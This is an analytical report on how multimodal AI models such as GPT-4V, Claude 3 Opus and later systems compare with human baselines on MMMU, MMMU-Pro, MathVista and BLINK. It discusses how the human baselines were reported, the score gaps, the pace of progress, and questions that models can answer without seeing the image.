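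Either the closed-book or the open-book score could be the fairer comparison for the models. A model tested without web access can't look anything up, which suggests comparing it with people who have no books. But its training may have covered thousands of textbooks, and people at work can normally consult references. Allowing books makes the test less about what people remember and more about what they can do at work.

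### What should a report on human scores include?

Researchers have begun to set standards for reporting such studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), one of the more detailed, covers how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but its items on human baselines would apply equally well to a test with images. Under these items, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the AI system's test. They should briefly justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they use for the model.

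The MMMU study reports the number of students, their level of education and the resources they could use. Its weakest point is how it summarizes the human scores. A model's score is its accuracy on the whole set of questions, while the "best" human score uses the highest of three people's scores in each subject. Yue and colleagues don't justify that choice or give the overall mean. They also don't say how they found the 90 students or whether any of them had helped to collect the questions.

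MathVista and MMVU document their human tests fairly well. Both give time limits and describe the participants. MMVU also reports that two of its authors took the test, so readers can decide how much that matters.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has a separate set of items for evaluations without a human baseline. Developers should explain why a human comparison was not appropriate or feasible and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. MMMU-Pro does better on these items than one might expect, because Yue and colleagues give their reason for not testing people, describe how they estimated human performance, and publish the counts behind the estimate. A reader can even find a misprint in those counts, since the figures for the lowest group add up to 625 questions instead of 577. This reporting makes the estimate's weaknesses easier to find, but the estimate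 is still a poor substitute for testing people.

Developers don't yet follow such standards consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but they covered many inconsistently, and all three omitted a few. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting scheme, adds a small trial before the main test, in which evaluators try out the evaluation and calibrate the baselines. Such a trial on MMMU could have shown how much three students' scores vary on 30 questions.

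### Is a rough baseline better than none?

Zhao and colleagues reasonably describe their human scores as "rough but informative". Without any human scores, a model's 56.8% on MMMU would be hard to interpret, because the remaining questions might be too difficult or too badly written for anyone to answer. The students' results rule out both explanations for most of the questions. They also make large gaps convincing, because even the lowest of the three human scores is 19 points above GPT-4V's.

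A much better baseline would take far more testing time. To measure one student's score with a standard error of 2 points instead of 6.9, researchers would need about 360 questions in that student's subject, twelve times as many as MMMU used. At the four minutes per question that MathVista allowed, that would take each student 24 hours, or more than 2,000 hours for all 90. Testing more students on the same 30 questions would improve the estimate of the average with less work, though it would not identify the best student much more reliably.

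A rough baseline becomes a problem when a model's score gets close to it. For example, a model that scores 85% on MMMU is above the typical student but below the "best" score. If luck accounts for about half of the top group's lead, those students' true average is also around 85%, and the model has already matched them even though its score is below their reported one.

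## What did GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus score against people?

On MMMU's 900 validation questions, GPT-4V scored 56.8% and Claude 3 Opus 59.4%. The medium group of students scored 82.6%. The two models' scores were among the best of any multimodal model as of March 2024, but newer models have long since passed them.

The table below gives the two models' scores on the main benchmarks of the time. Yue and colleagues ran GPT-4V on MMMU, and Lu and colleagues ran it on MathVista. All the Claude 3 Opus scores come from Anthropic's technical report, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Anthropic took GPT-4V's scores on the last three benchmarks from OpenAI. A dash means none of these sources gives a score.

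| Benchmark | GPT-4V | Claude 3 Opus | People | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation set | 56.8% | 59.4% | 82.6% (medium), 88.6% (best) | Zero-shot |
| MMMU, test set | 55.7% | – | – | Zero-shot |
| MathVista, testmini | 49.9% | 50.5% | 60.3% | GPT-4V: entered by hand in a chat window; Opus: zero-shot with chain of thought |
| AI2D | 78.2% | 88.1% | – | Zero-shot |
| ChartQA | 78.5% | 80.8% | – | Chain of thought; GPT-4V also had four worked examples |
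| DocVQA | 88.4% | 89.3% | – | Zero-shot |

### How large were the gaps?

On MMMU, GPT-4V scored 25.8 points below the medium students and Claude 3 Opus scored 23.2 points below them. The gaps to the "best" students were 31.8 and 29.2 points, although luck probably inflates that human score. Even the lowest group of students beat the models by 19.4 and 16.8 points. The normalised gaps to the medium students were 0.43 and 0.38, so both models scored more than halfway between guessing and a typical final-year student.

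The gaps on MathVista were much smaller, at 10.4 points for GPT-4V and 9.8 for Claude 3 Opus, or about 0.24 after normalisation. They were smaller only because MathVista's crowd workers scored 22 points below MMMU's medium students. The models themselves scored 7 to 9 points lower on MathVista than on MMMU.

Anthropic lists no human scores for AI2D, ChartQA or DocVQA, so those results are little help in measuring the gap between models and people. By then, ChartQA and DocVQA also did little to separate models from one another. On MMMU, Opus scored 59.4%, ahead of the two smaller models released with it, Sonnet at 53.1% and Haiku at 50.2%. The order was reversed on ChartQA, where Haiku led with 81.7% and Opus came last with 80.8%. On DocVQA, all three scored within a point of each other.

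The 10-point difference between GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus on AI2D looks more substantial, but part of it may come from Anthropic enlarging some images so that the longer edge measured 800 pixels, which improved performance by 3–4%. Anthropic doesn't say in its report whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-4V.

### Was Claude 3 Opus better than GPT-4V?

Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4V by 2.6 points on MMMU, which is weak evidence that it was the better model. The lead is 1.1 standard errors of the difference if the two runs are independent, and about 1.6 if the models' answers have a correlation of 0.5. Both figures are below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

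Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4V themselves, while Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus and supplied the result. A developer can try several prompts on the public validation set and report the best score. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, but the withheld test set would have been a better check. Yue and colleagues list no test score for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic described its MMMU result as state of the art, although its table lists the same score, 59.4%, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

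Tech & Engineering accounts for Claude 3 Opus's entire overall lead over GPT-4V. On the 210 validation questions in that discipline, Anthropic reports 50.6% for Claude 3 Opus and 36.7% for GPT-4V, a difference of nearly three standard errors. On the other 690 questions the two models were about level, with Claude 3 Opus at 62% and GPT-4V at 63%. GPT-4V was ahead in Science, Health & Medicine, and Humanities & Social Science, and Claude 3 Opus was ahead in Business and Art & Design, but none of these differences is clearly larger than noise.

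### Which MMMU questions did GPT-4V miss?

GPT-4V scored 76.1% on the test questions that Yue and colleagues had rated easy, 55.6% on the medium ones and 31.2% on the hard ones. Guessing would give about 24% across the test set, so GPT-4V was only about 7 points better than chance on the hard questions.

GPT-4V led the best of five open models in the same comparison by 35 points on easy questions, but by less than 2 points on hard ones. Yue and colleagues don't break down the students' scores by difficulty, so we can't tell from their data whether the gap between GPT-4V and people was widest on the hard questions.

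GPT-4V's test scores ranged from 76.3% in Humanities & Social Science to 41.7% in Tech & Engineering. The students' scores varied far less, with the medium group scoring between 78.8% and 86.0% in all six disciplines in Yue and colleagues' validation results. In those results, GPT-4V trailed the medium group by 12.5 points in Humanities & Social Science and by 42.4 points in Tech & Engineering. Some unevenness is to be expected, because a single model had to answer the questions in every subject.

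Yue and colleagues explain the pattern by the complexity of the images and the amount of reasoning required. That explanation fits engineering but fits Business less well. Accounting and economics questions often require several steps of calculation from a table, yet GPT-4V scored 69.7% and 70.8% on them. Its overall Business score, 64.3%, was almost the same as its Art & Design score. GPT-4V may have done well in Business because a table consists mostly of words and numbers, which are easier for a language model to work with than the lines of a circuit diagram.

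GPT-4V outscored the other models on all the common image types. The open models did fairly well on photographs and paintings, which are common in training data. Every model scored very low on geometric shapes, sheet music and chemical structures, with some close to chance.

GPT-4V's average score in Art & Design hides how poorly it did on music, one of the subjects in that category. It scored 80.5% on design questions and 75.5% on art theory. On the 334 music questions, which included reading musical notation, it scored 38.6%, barely above the 31.7% expected from guessing.

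### What kinds of mistakes were they?

Expert annotators examined 150 randomly chosen GPT-4V errors and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 35% to perception, 29% to a lack of knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. Another 6% came from misunderstanding the question's text, and the rest from refusals, faulty annotations and problems extracting the answer.

One of the perceptual errors involved a political cartoon that portrayed the United States as a saviour. GPT-4V based its answer on associations with the word "imperialism" instead of on what the cartoon showed. Yue and colleagues describe this as a bias towards text, in which the model relies more on the words in a question than on the picture.

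The order of the three main causes is uncertain. With 150 errors, the 9-point difference between perception and reasoning is only about 1.4 standard errors. The shares also depend on how errors are classified. Counting errors like the one about the automaton diagram as misreadings would raise perception's share above 35%.

Still, the percentages give a rough estimate of how much GPT-4V could have gained from better vision alone. It got 43.2% of the validation questions wrong. If 35% of those errors were perceptual and all of them had become correct answers, its score would have risen by about 15 points to 72%, still almost 11 points below the medium students. The estimate is also generous, because a model that reads a diagram correctly can still reason incorrectly about it. To reach the students' level, GPT-4V would also have had to eliminate its reasoning errors.

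### Where did GPT-4V already beat people?

On MathVista, GPT-4V outscored the crowd workers on geometry problems, 50.5% to 48.4%, and on textbook questions, 65.2% to 63.2%. It also did better on algebra problems and on questions with tables, function plots, geometry diagrams or scatter plots.

These leads were mostly unimpressive. MathVista's 1,000 public questions average about 200 for each of five task types, and a 2-point difference on 200 questions could easily be due to chance. The results do show that GPT-4V was roughly level with the crowd workers on material that resembles schoolwork.

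GPT-4V did much worse when the questions depended on everyday judgement. On numeric common sense, which involves knowing what quantities are plausible in ordinary situations, people scored 53.8% and GPT-4V scored 20.1%. A program that picked the most frequent answers scored 19.4%. On logical reasoning, which includes puzzles like those in IQ tests, people scored 40.7% and GPT-4V scored 21.6%, slightly below the program's 24.3%. The overall gap of 10.4 points therefore averages over some categories where GPT-4V and people scored about the same and another where they were more than 30 points apart.

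### BLINK: judgements that people make at a glance

*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests visual judgements that require almost no knowledge. Its 3,807 multiple-choice questions cover 14 tasks, most of them classic problems from computer vision, and people can usually answer each question within seconds. In one task, the test-taker sees two points marked in a photograph and picks the one closer to the camera. In another, the test-taker sees a point marked in one picture and finds the same spot among four points in a second picture, taken from a different angle or in different light. In a third, the test-taker picks the real photograph from a set of otherwise computer-generated images.

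On BLINK, people scored 95.70% on average, GPT-4V scored 51.26% and Claude 3 Opus scored 44.11%. Guessing would give 38.09%, because many of the questions have only two options. The models' gaps to people were 44.4 and 51.6 points, or 0.77 and 0.90 when normalised. GPT-4V was less than a quarter of the way from guessing to the human baseline and Claude 3 Opus only about a tenth, whereas both were more than halfway on MMMU's college exams.

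People scored 99.42% at matching a point between two pictures, while GPT-4V scored 37.21% and Claude 3 Opus 31.40%, with chance at 25%. People scored 99.19% at judging which point is closer, and both models scored under 60%, with chance at 50%. GPT-4V came nearest to people at judging which of two images looks more like a third, where it scored 83.09% and people scored 96.70%.

One of the 14 task scores in the human average comes from the people who built the benchmark. Fu and colleagues answered the IQ-test questions themselves, and they warn that their score of 80% may not be typical. Leaving out this task would raise the human average slightly.

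BLINK also compares the two models, with the same outside testers running both. GPT-4V was 7 points ahead, which is more than four standard errors if the runs are independent. This is another reason to give little weight to Claude 3 Opus's small lead on MMMU, though the two results don't contradict each other because the benchmarks test different skills. Claude 3 Opus did far better on one BLINK task, picking out the real photograph, scoring 62.12% to GPT-4V's 30.30%.

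A few of the scores are too low to reflect poor vision alone. In the jigsaw task, the test-taker chooses which of two pieces fits a gap in a picture, so guessing would score about 50%. Claude 3 Opus scored 32.67%, and another model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 3.33%. Most likely, the models often failed to choose either piece, or gave their choice in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. This makes little difference to the overall result, since raising Claude 3 Opus to 50% on the jigsaw task would add only 1.2 points to its average.

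GPT-4V's scores also depended on how the questions marked points in an image. BLINK marks them with small circles, and Fu and colleagues tested different sizes and colours on three of the tasks. GPT-4V scored higher with red circles than with grey ones on all three, but the best size depended on the task. The main tests used red circles with a radius of 10 pixels, the best size on average.

Even so, GPT-4V often got the markers' positions wrong. Fu and colleagues examined 140 of its errors, ten from each task. In 20.0% of them, the model misstated where a circle was. In another 24.2%, it invented fine details such as a pattern or texture. These errors suggest that GPT-4V often failed before it reached any reasoning, by getting wrong what was in the picture or where. The percentages don't show how common each problem was across the benchmark, because every task contributed the same number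 of errors.

The pictures contained enough information for software to answer many of the questions. Fu and colleagues ran specialist vision programs on the validation set for six of the tasks. A program for matching points between images scored 96.51%, while GPT-4V scored 33.72%. A program for estimating depth scored 97.58%, compared with 59.68% for GPT-4V. But the program for detecting generated images scored 68.94% on a task where people scored 100%.

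Fu and colleagues take the specialists' results as a sign that multimodal models could improve with suitable data and training, for example by learning from the specialists' outputs. They added GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to the published comparison. It scored 59.03%, almost 37 points below people.

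## How quickly did the gap close?

Models reached the medium students' score on MMMU about 13 months after the release of Claude 3 Opus. On the validation set, Claude 3 Opus scored 59.4% in March 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 82.9%, just above the medium students' 82.6%. The table below covers only this set of 900 questions, because scores from different versions of a benchmark don't form a single series. A negative gap means the model scored higher than the students.

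| Model | Date | Score | Gap to medium students (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Nov 2023 | 56.8% | 25.8 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 59.4% | 23.2 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 63.1% | 19.5 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 69.1% | 13.5 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 68.3% | 14.3 | 0.24 |
| o1 | Sept 2024 | 78.2% | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 82.9% | −0.3 | 0.00 |
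| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 84.2% | −1.6 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 85.4% | −2.8 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Apr 2026 | 86% | −3.4 | −0.06 |

Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4V themselves, and the other scores come from developers. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* lists the scores from March to June 2024. The o1 score is from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and the o3 and GPT-5 scores are from its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* reprints OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.1. AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists the score for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

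### When did models pass each human score?

OpenAI's o1 was the first model in the series to outscore the lowest group of students (76.2%). OpenAI announced its score on 12 September 2024 and called it the first model "competitive with human experts" on MMMU. That was fair if it meant the lowest group, but o1 was still 4.4 points behind the medium group. OpenAI released only an early version that day, o1-preview, for which it gave no MMMU score. It released o1 itself in December.

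o3 passed the medium students by only 0.3 points, while the standard error of its score is about 1.3 points. On another 900 questions of the same kind, it could easily have come out slightly behind. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) dates to 13 November 2025, was 2.8 points ahead. It is safer to say that models drew level with the medium students during 2025 than to pick a month.

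Of the models in the table, Qwen 3.6 Plus came closest to the "best" students' 88.6%, falling 2.6 points short. But luck probably inflated that score. If the top students' true average is around 85% or 86%, GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus already matched them.

Developers had a published human score to aim at for most of this period. Yue, Ni and colleagues added the students' results to the benchmark's website, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*, on 31 January 2024, a few months before the results appeared in the paper. o3 came out less than 15 months after the website update.

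Nearly all these dates depend on scores that developers reported for their own models on the public validation set, which are weaker evidence than scores on the withheld test set would be.

### How much of the gap was left?

On MMMU, guessing scores 60.5 points below the medium students. GPT-4o, released only two months after Claude 3 Opus, scored 69.1% against the students' 82.6%, which left 22% of that gap, about half of what GPT-4V had left. By September 2024, o1 had reduced the remainder to 7%.

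These figures depend on the human baseline. Against the "best" students, GPT-4o's normalised gap is 0.29 instead of 0.22, and o3's is 0.09 instead of zero.

### MathVista and CharXiv

Models passed the human score on MathVista much sooner. When the benchmark appeared in October 2023, its crowd workers scored 60.3%. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus both scored about 50%, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 58.1% in April 2024. In May, about seven months after the benchmark appeared, GPT-4o scored 63.8% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.7% in June, 17 points more than Anthropic had reported for Claude 3 Opus three months earlier.

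The gap closed this quickly in large part because the human score was low. If the human score had been 80%, as it might be for people trained in mathematics, o1's 73.9% in September 2024 would still have been below it.

MathVista scores kept rising well past the crowd workers'. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*, which reposts a model's documentation, lists developer-reported scores of 87.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small 2026 model, and 79.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores can't show how the models compare with mathematicians, because MathVista has no expert baseline.

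Models have made similar progress on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. On its reasoning questions, OpenAI reports 56.7% for GPT-4.1, 78.6% for o3 and 81.1% for GPT-5. All three could write and run Python code while answering, which might help them examine a chart in detail, so the scores are more useful for comparing models with one another than with people who only looked at the charts.

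Small changes in set-up can also affect such scores. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) notes that the company revised o3's published results on CharXiv and MathVista because the original evaluation had left out a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

### MMMU-Pro, one tester and one prompt

Vals AI, a company that tests models from many developers, has a more consistent series of results. It ran MMMU-Pro, the harder revision of MMMU, with the same prompt for every model and one attempt per question. In early 2025, Vals AI's *MMMU Benchmark* reported that even the leading models performed well below human experts. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had archived MMMU-Pro as saturated and stopped testing new models on it.

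| Model | Released | Vals score | Normalised gap to medium students | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | Aug 2024 | 64.0% | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 77.4% | 0.08 | 1.23 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 80.4% | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 81.5% | 0.01 | 1.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 87.5% | −0.09 | 1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 89.3% | −0.13 | 2.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 90.6% | −0.15 | 2.27 |

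Vals uses a version of MMMU-Pro in which most questions have four options. Yue and colleagues give human scores on it of 82.1% for the medium students and 88.6% for the "best"; random guessing would score 24.9%. These are the students' actual results on the 577 questions that MMMU-Pro shares with the original validation set, so they depend on fewer assumptions than the ten-option estimates. Applying them to the whole benchmark still requires assuming that the students would have done equally well on the other two-thirds of the questions.

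In Vals's results, models first passed the medium students in November 2025. GPT-5.1 led them narrowly with 83.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro led them by more than 5 points. By September 2026, 37 of the 93 models in the table had passed them, including some very cheap models.

Six models had also passed the "best" students. Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest lead, at 2.0 points. The standard error is about 0.7 points for its score and about 1.3 points for the human score, not counting luck in the choice of the top students. Its lead over the "best" group is therefore uncertain, though its 8.5-point lead over the medium group is clear.

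The top models were also close to one another. Claude Fable 5.1 led sixth-placed GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.8 points. Without a question-by-question comparison, a lead of less than about 2 points could be noise.

The official MMMU-Pro score is lower because it averages the results on ten-option questions and on questions shown entirely as images. For GPT-4o's May 2024 version, Yue and colleagues measured 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% with images only, for an official score of 51.9%. The model's normalised gap to the medium students was 0.22 on the original MMMU, 0.30 on four-option MMMU-Pro and 0.42 on the official score. These differences are as large as a year of progress on one version, so a chart that mixed versions could show a false trend.

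Later models' scores drop less on the official version. OpenAI reports 78.4% for GPT-5, 3 points below its Vals score, compared with a 13-point drop for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports 79.5% for GPT-5.2 and 81.2% for GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. If OpenAI still averages the two parts as it did for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 was 0.4 points above the medium students' estimated 80.8% and 4.2 points below the top group's 85.4%. On Vals's four-option version, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5%, more than 5 points above the medium students.

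### Are points a fair measure of speed?

A 10-point gain is probably harder to make from 85% than from 60%. A model that goes from 60% to 70% has to solve a quarter of the questions it used to get wrong, while one that goes from 85% to 95% has to solve two-thirds. The questions left at 85% are also likely to be harder, since a stronger model has already failed them.

In Vals's results, GPT-4o answered 36.0% of the questions incorrectly. Eight months later, o3 answered 19.6% incorrectly, a gain of 16.4 points. Claude Fable 5.1 then answered 9.4% incorrectly, a gain of only 10.2 points. The error rate fell by about half each time.

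Log-odds are a common way to allow for this. If p is the share of correct answers,

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1 and 88% has about 2. The measure comes from a simple model of testing in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. If all questions were equally difficult, equal steps in ability would give equal steps in log-odds. Real questions vary in difficulty, so this is an approximation, but it is usually better than treating every percentage point as equal.

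The gains from GPT-4o to o3 and from o3 to Claude Fable 5.1 are almost the same in log-odds, at 0.84 and 0.86, but the second took more than 16 months, about twice as long as the first. The gain per month fell by about half in log-odds and by about 70% in points.

Even this slowdown could come from the benchmark, because the formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If faulty questions limited it to 95%, replacing 1 with 0.95 in the formula would reduce the slowdown to about a third. With a limit of 91%, progress would look faster after o3 than before it. The audit by Wang and colleagues suggested that about 9% of MMMU-Pro's questions might have serious faults, which would put the limit close to Claude Fable 5.1's 90.6%. That estimate is rough, and models can match a wrong answer key by luck, so these scores aren't enough to tell whether progress slowed.

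### How much came from chain-of-thought reasoning?

The clearest evidence on causes comes from ablations, which change one part of a system and keep the rest the same. When Yue and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write out its reasoning before answering, its score on ten-option MMMU-Pro rose from 42.7% to 55.0% with no change to the model itself.

The effect of written reasoning depended on the subject. GPT-4o gained 14.5 points in Tech & Engineering, 8.2 in Science and only 1.6 in Art & Design, so the largest gain came where GPT-4V had been furthest behind the students. Written reasoning didn't help every model, though. The open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained 2.3 points in Tech & Engineering but lost 17.1 in Art & Design. Another open model, VILA-1.5-40B, got a lower overall score. Yue and colleagues suggest this may be because it had trouble following the instructions and keeping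 to the answer format.

OpenAI went further with o1 by training the model to reason. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make the model better at breaking a problem into steps, noticing its mistakes and trying another approach. o1 scored 9.1 points more than GPT-4o on MMMU and 10.1 more on MathVista. This comparison is weaker evidence than an ablation, because the two models may have differed in other ways. OpenAI did show that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and more time to think, but its graphs used AIME, a mathematics exam for high-school students, rather than a visual benchmark.

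A comparison of two other OpenAI models gives a similar result. o3, which reasons at length before answering, beat GPT-4.1, which doesn't, by 8 points on MMMU, 16 on the official MMMU-Pro score and 22 on CharXiv. OpenAI also made a cleaner comparison on CharXiv by running the same model, GPT-5, at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it thinks. It found that going above the low level added "quite a few percentage points".

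Vals also ran nine models with and without their thinking mode, in which a model reasons at greater length before it answers. Thinking raised every model's score, by 1.3 to 9.4 points, with a median of 3.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, went from 71.5% to 75.1%, and Grok 4 Fast from 63.4% to 72.8%. These gains understate the effect of written reasoning, because Vals's prompt asked every model to think step by step even with thinking mode off.

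Scores also rose a lot with thinking mode off. Claude Opus 4 scored 73.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.1%. Turning thinking on raised Opus 4.5's score by only 1.9 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 68.0% to 79.5% between its April and September 2025 previews, also with thinking off. These gains show that longer reasoning when answering explains only part of the progress. Reasoning training could still be the cause, because it may improve a model's answers even with thinking off.

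Output token counts support this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did better than o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens on several task types, including visual reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 89.0% using about 3,000 tokens per question, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% using about 9,300.

### Better images and image tools

Models can also improve when they receive more detailed images. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark in which a model operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% at first and 74.0% with a new setting that preserved the images' original resolution. This setting alone moved the model from well below the human score of 72.4% given by OpenAI to slightly above it.

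The effect on MMMU was probably smaller, because many of its images remain readable at a modest size, while screenshots contain tiny buttons and text that disappear when software shrinks the image. Higher resolution can still help with some diagrams, as Anthropic found with AI2D.

Models may also have become better at reading images of the same quality. OpenAI turned reasoning off and tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on OmniDocBench, which measures how accurately a model transcribes documents. The average error fell from 0.140 for GPT-5.2 to 0.109 for GPT-5.4, where 0 is a perfect transcription. Longer reasoning can't explain this improvement, but changes in training or image processing could, so the result doesn't show that the image encoder improved.

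Another change was to let models work on the image while they reason. o3 can crop a picture, zoom in on a detail or rotate an upside-down page, then continue reasoning with the new image. This lets it use more of its capacity on the part that matters. With this approach, o3 scored 95.7% on V*, a test of visual search that OpenAI then considered largely solved. OpenAI warned that o3 could still misread what it saw, even after choosing the right part of the image.

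Tools seem to have contributed little to the gains on MMMU-Pro. Allowing them raised scores by 0.9 points for both GPT-5.4 (from 81.2% to 82.1%) and GPT-5.2 (from 79.5% to 80.4%). Both models already scored close to the medium student result without tools. Tools could help far more on a test that depends on finding small details.

Of the three causes, written reasoning has the strongest evidence on MMMU. Better image input has a large measured effect on tasks involving computer screens, but there is no comparable ablation on MMMU. No published experiment measures how much each cause contributed to the rise from Claude 3 Opus to the 2026 models. Other causes may also have contributed, such as larger models, more training data and contamination.

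### When a low score is a fault in the test

Qwen 3.5 Plus has the lowest score in Vals's table, even though it is a recent model and the table includes much older ones such as GPT-4o. Its score of 22.8% is slightly below the 24.9% expected from guessing. Taken at face value, the score would mean that the model can't use images at all.

A fault in the test run is much more likely, because Qwen 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same series, scored 81.9% on the same questions. The images may not have reached Qwen 3.5 Plus, or the scoring program may have failed to extract its answers. Truncated responses are a less likely cause, because both models averaged about 7,600 tokens per question.

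The score could be close to chance by coincidence. Suppose 82% of a model's answers are correct, but a technical fault loses 72% of its responses and the program marks them wrong. The model would score 0.28 × 82%, or about 23%.

Smaller faults are harder to notice because the score still looks plausible. Grok 4.5 scored 61.8% on Vals's test, while the earlier Grok 4.3 scored 83.1%. Grok 4.5's responses took almost 12 minutes on average, far longer than most other models', so some may have timed out. A model that would normally score 85% would drop to 62% if 27% of its responses were lost. Without the logs, we can't tell whether this happened or Grok 4.5 is worse than Grok 4.3.

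A low score caused by a fault of this kind can make a strong model seem far behind people, and a later correction can look like sudden progress. Comparing a surprising result with the developer's own score and with the scores of closely related models is a quick check. Reading a few dozen of the responses marked wrong is better, because it can show whether the model misread the picture or never received it.

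## How much of the score comes from seeing the image?

A model can answer some MMMU questions correctly without the image. Yue and colleagues tested this in their first paper by giving GPT-4 the questions and answer options without the images. It scored 34.9% on the validation set, compared with 22.1% for random guessing and 56.8% for GPT-4V with the images.

To work out how much of a score survives without the images, it helps to subtract chance from both figures. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) gives the formula:

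blind share = (blind score − chance level) / (score with images − chance level)

For GPT-4 and GPT-4V, this ratio is 12.8 / 34.7, or 0.37, so the text alone could account for a little over a third of what GPT-4V scored above chance. The figure is rough because these were two separate models. Dividing the raw scores, 34.9 by 56.8, would give a misleading 0.61, because even a random guesser would get 0.39 by that method.

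The blind share varied a lot between disciplines. On the test set, GPT-4 scored 53.0% blind in Humanities & Social Science, where GPT-4V scored 76.3%, for a blind share of 0.56. In Business, GPT-4 scored 28.5% blind and GPT-4V scored 64.3%, for a blind share of only 0.09. Many accounting and economics questions put the figures in a table that is part of the image, so knowing the rules helps little without the image.

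Some open models from 2023 gained very little from the images. BLIP-2 scored 34.0% on the test set with them, while FLAN-T5-XXL, the language model it is built on, scored 31.2% without them.

### How can a model answer without the image?

One MMMU question asks test-takers to label the five stages of a bacteriophage infection in a figure. (A bacteriophage is a virus that infects bacteria.) All four options contain the same five stages, in these orders:

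- A: attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation, lysis
- B: penetration, attachment, biosynthesis, maturation, lysis
- C: biosynthesis, penetration, attachment, maturation, lysis
- D: attachment, maturation, biosynthesis, penetration, lysis

A virus has to attach to a cell before it can enter, which rules out B and C. It also has to enter before the cell can make and assemble new viruses, which rules out D. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, replied that it couldn't see the image but that A was likely, given the standard order of the steps. Textbook figures usually label the stages in sequence, so A was probably right, although the figure could have labelled them in any order.

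Another question shows a cartoon and asks which group gave its strongest support to the Grange, "represented by the standing figure". Llama-3-70B identified the Grange as a 19th-century organisation for American farmers and chose "Western farmers". Hardly anyone would need the image to answer, because the question names the organisation.

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a way to tell such cases apart. Each model answers every question four times: with the image and text, with the image only, with the text only, and with the options only. The bacteriophage question is answerable from the options alone, while the Grange question also needs the text.

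### How did MMMU-Pro try to fix this?

Yue and colleagues built MMMU-Pro in three steps, each meant to make the image harder to do without.

Yue and colleagues first gave the MMMU questions, without images, to four open text-only models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8×22B). They required an answer even when a model's output stated that the image was necessary. Each model attempted each question ten times, and a question counted as answerable by that model if more than five attempts were correct. They dropped every question that was answerable by at least three of the four models, then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 per subject.

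Second, MMMU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o proposed new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the results in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

Third, they made a version in which the model receives the whole question as a picture, with no separate text. Annotators displayed each question on a screen with varying backgrounds, fonts and text sizes, and took a screenshot or photograph of it.

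The filter in the first step is lenient. If each of the four models answers a question correctly half the time without the image, twice the rate expected from guessing, each has a 38% chance of getting more than five of its ten tries right. The chance that at least three models do so is about 15%, so MMMU-Pro would keep about 85% of such questions. The filter also depends on four models from 2024, and later models have more knowledge.

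The table gives each model's score on the original validation set and on the successive versions.

| | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Ten options | Whole question as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August version) | 65.8% | 60.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |
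| GPT-4o mini | 59.4% | 55.3% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
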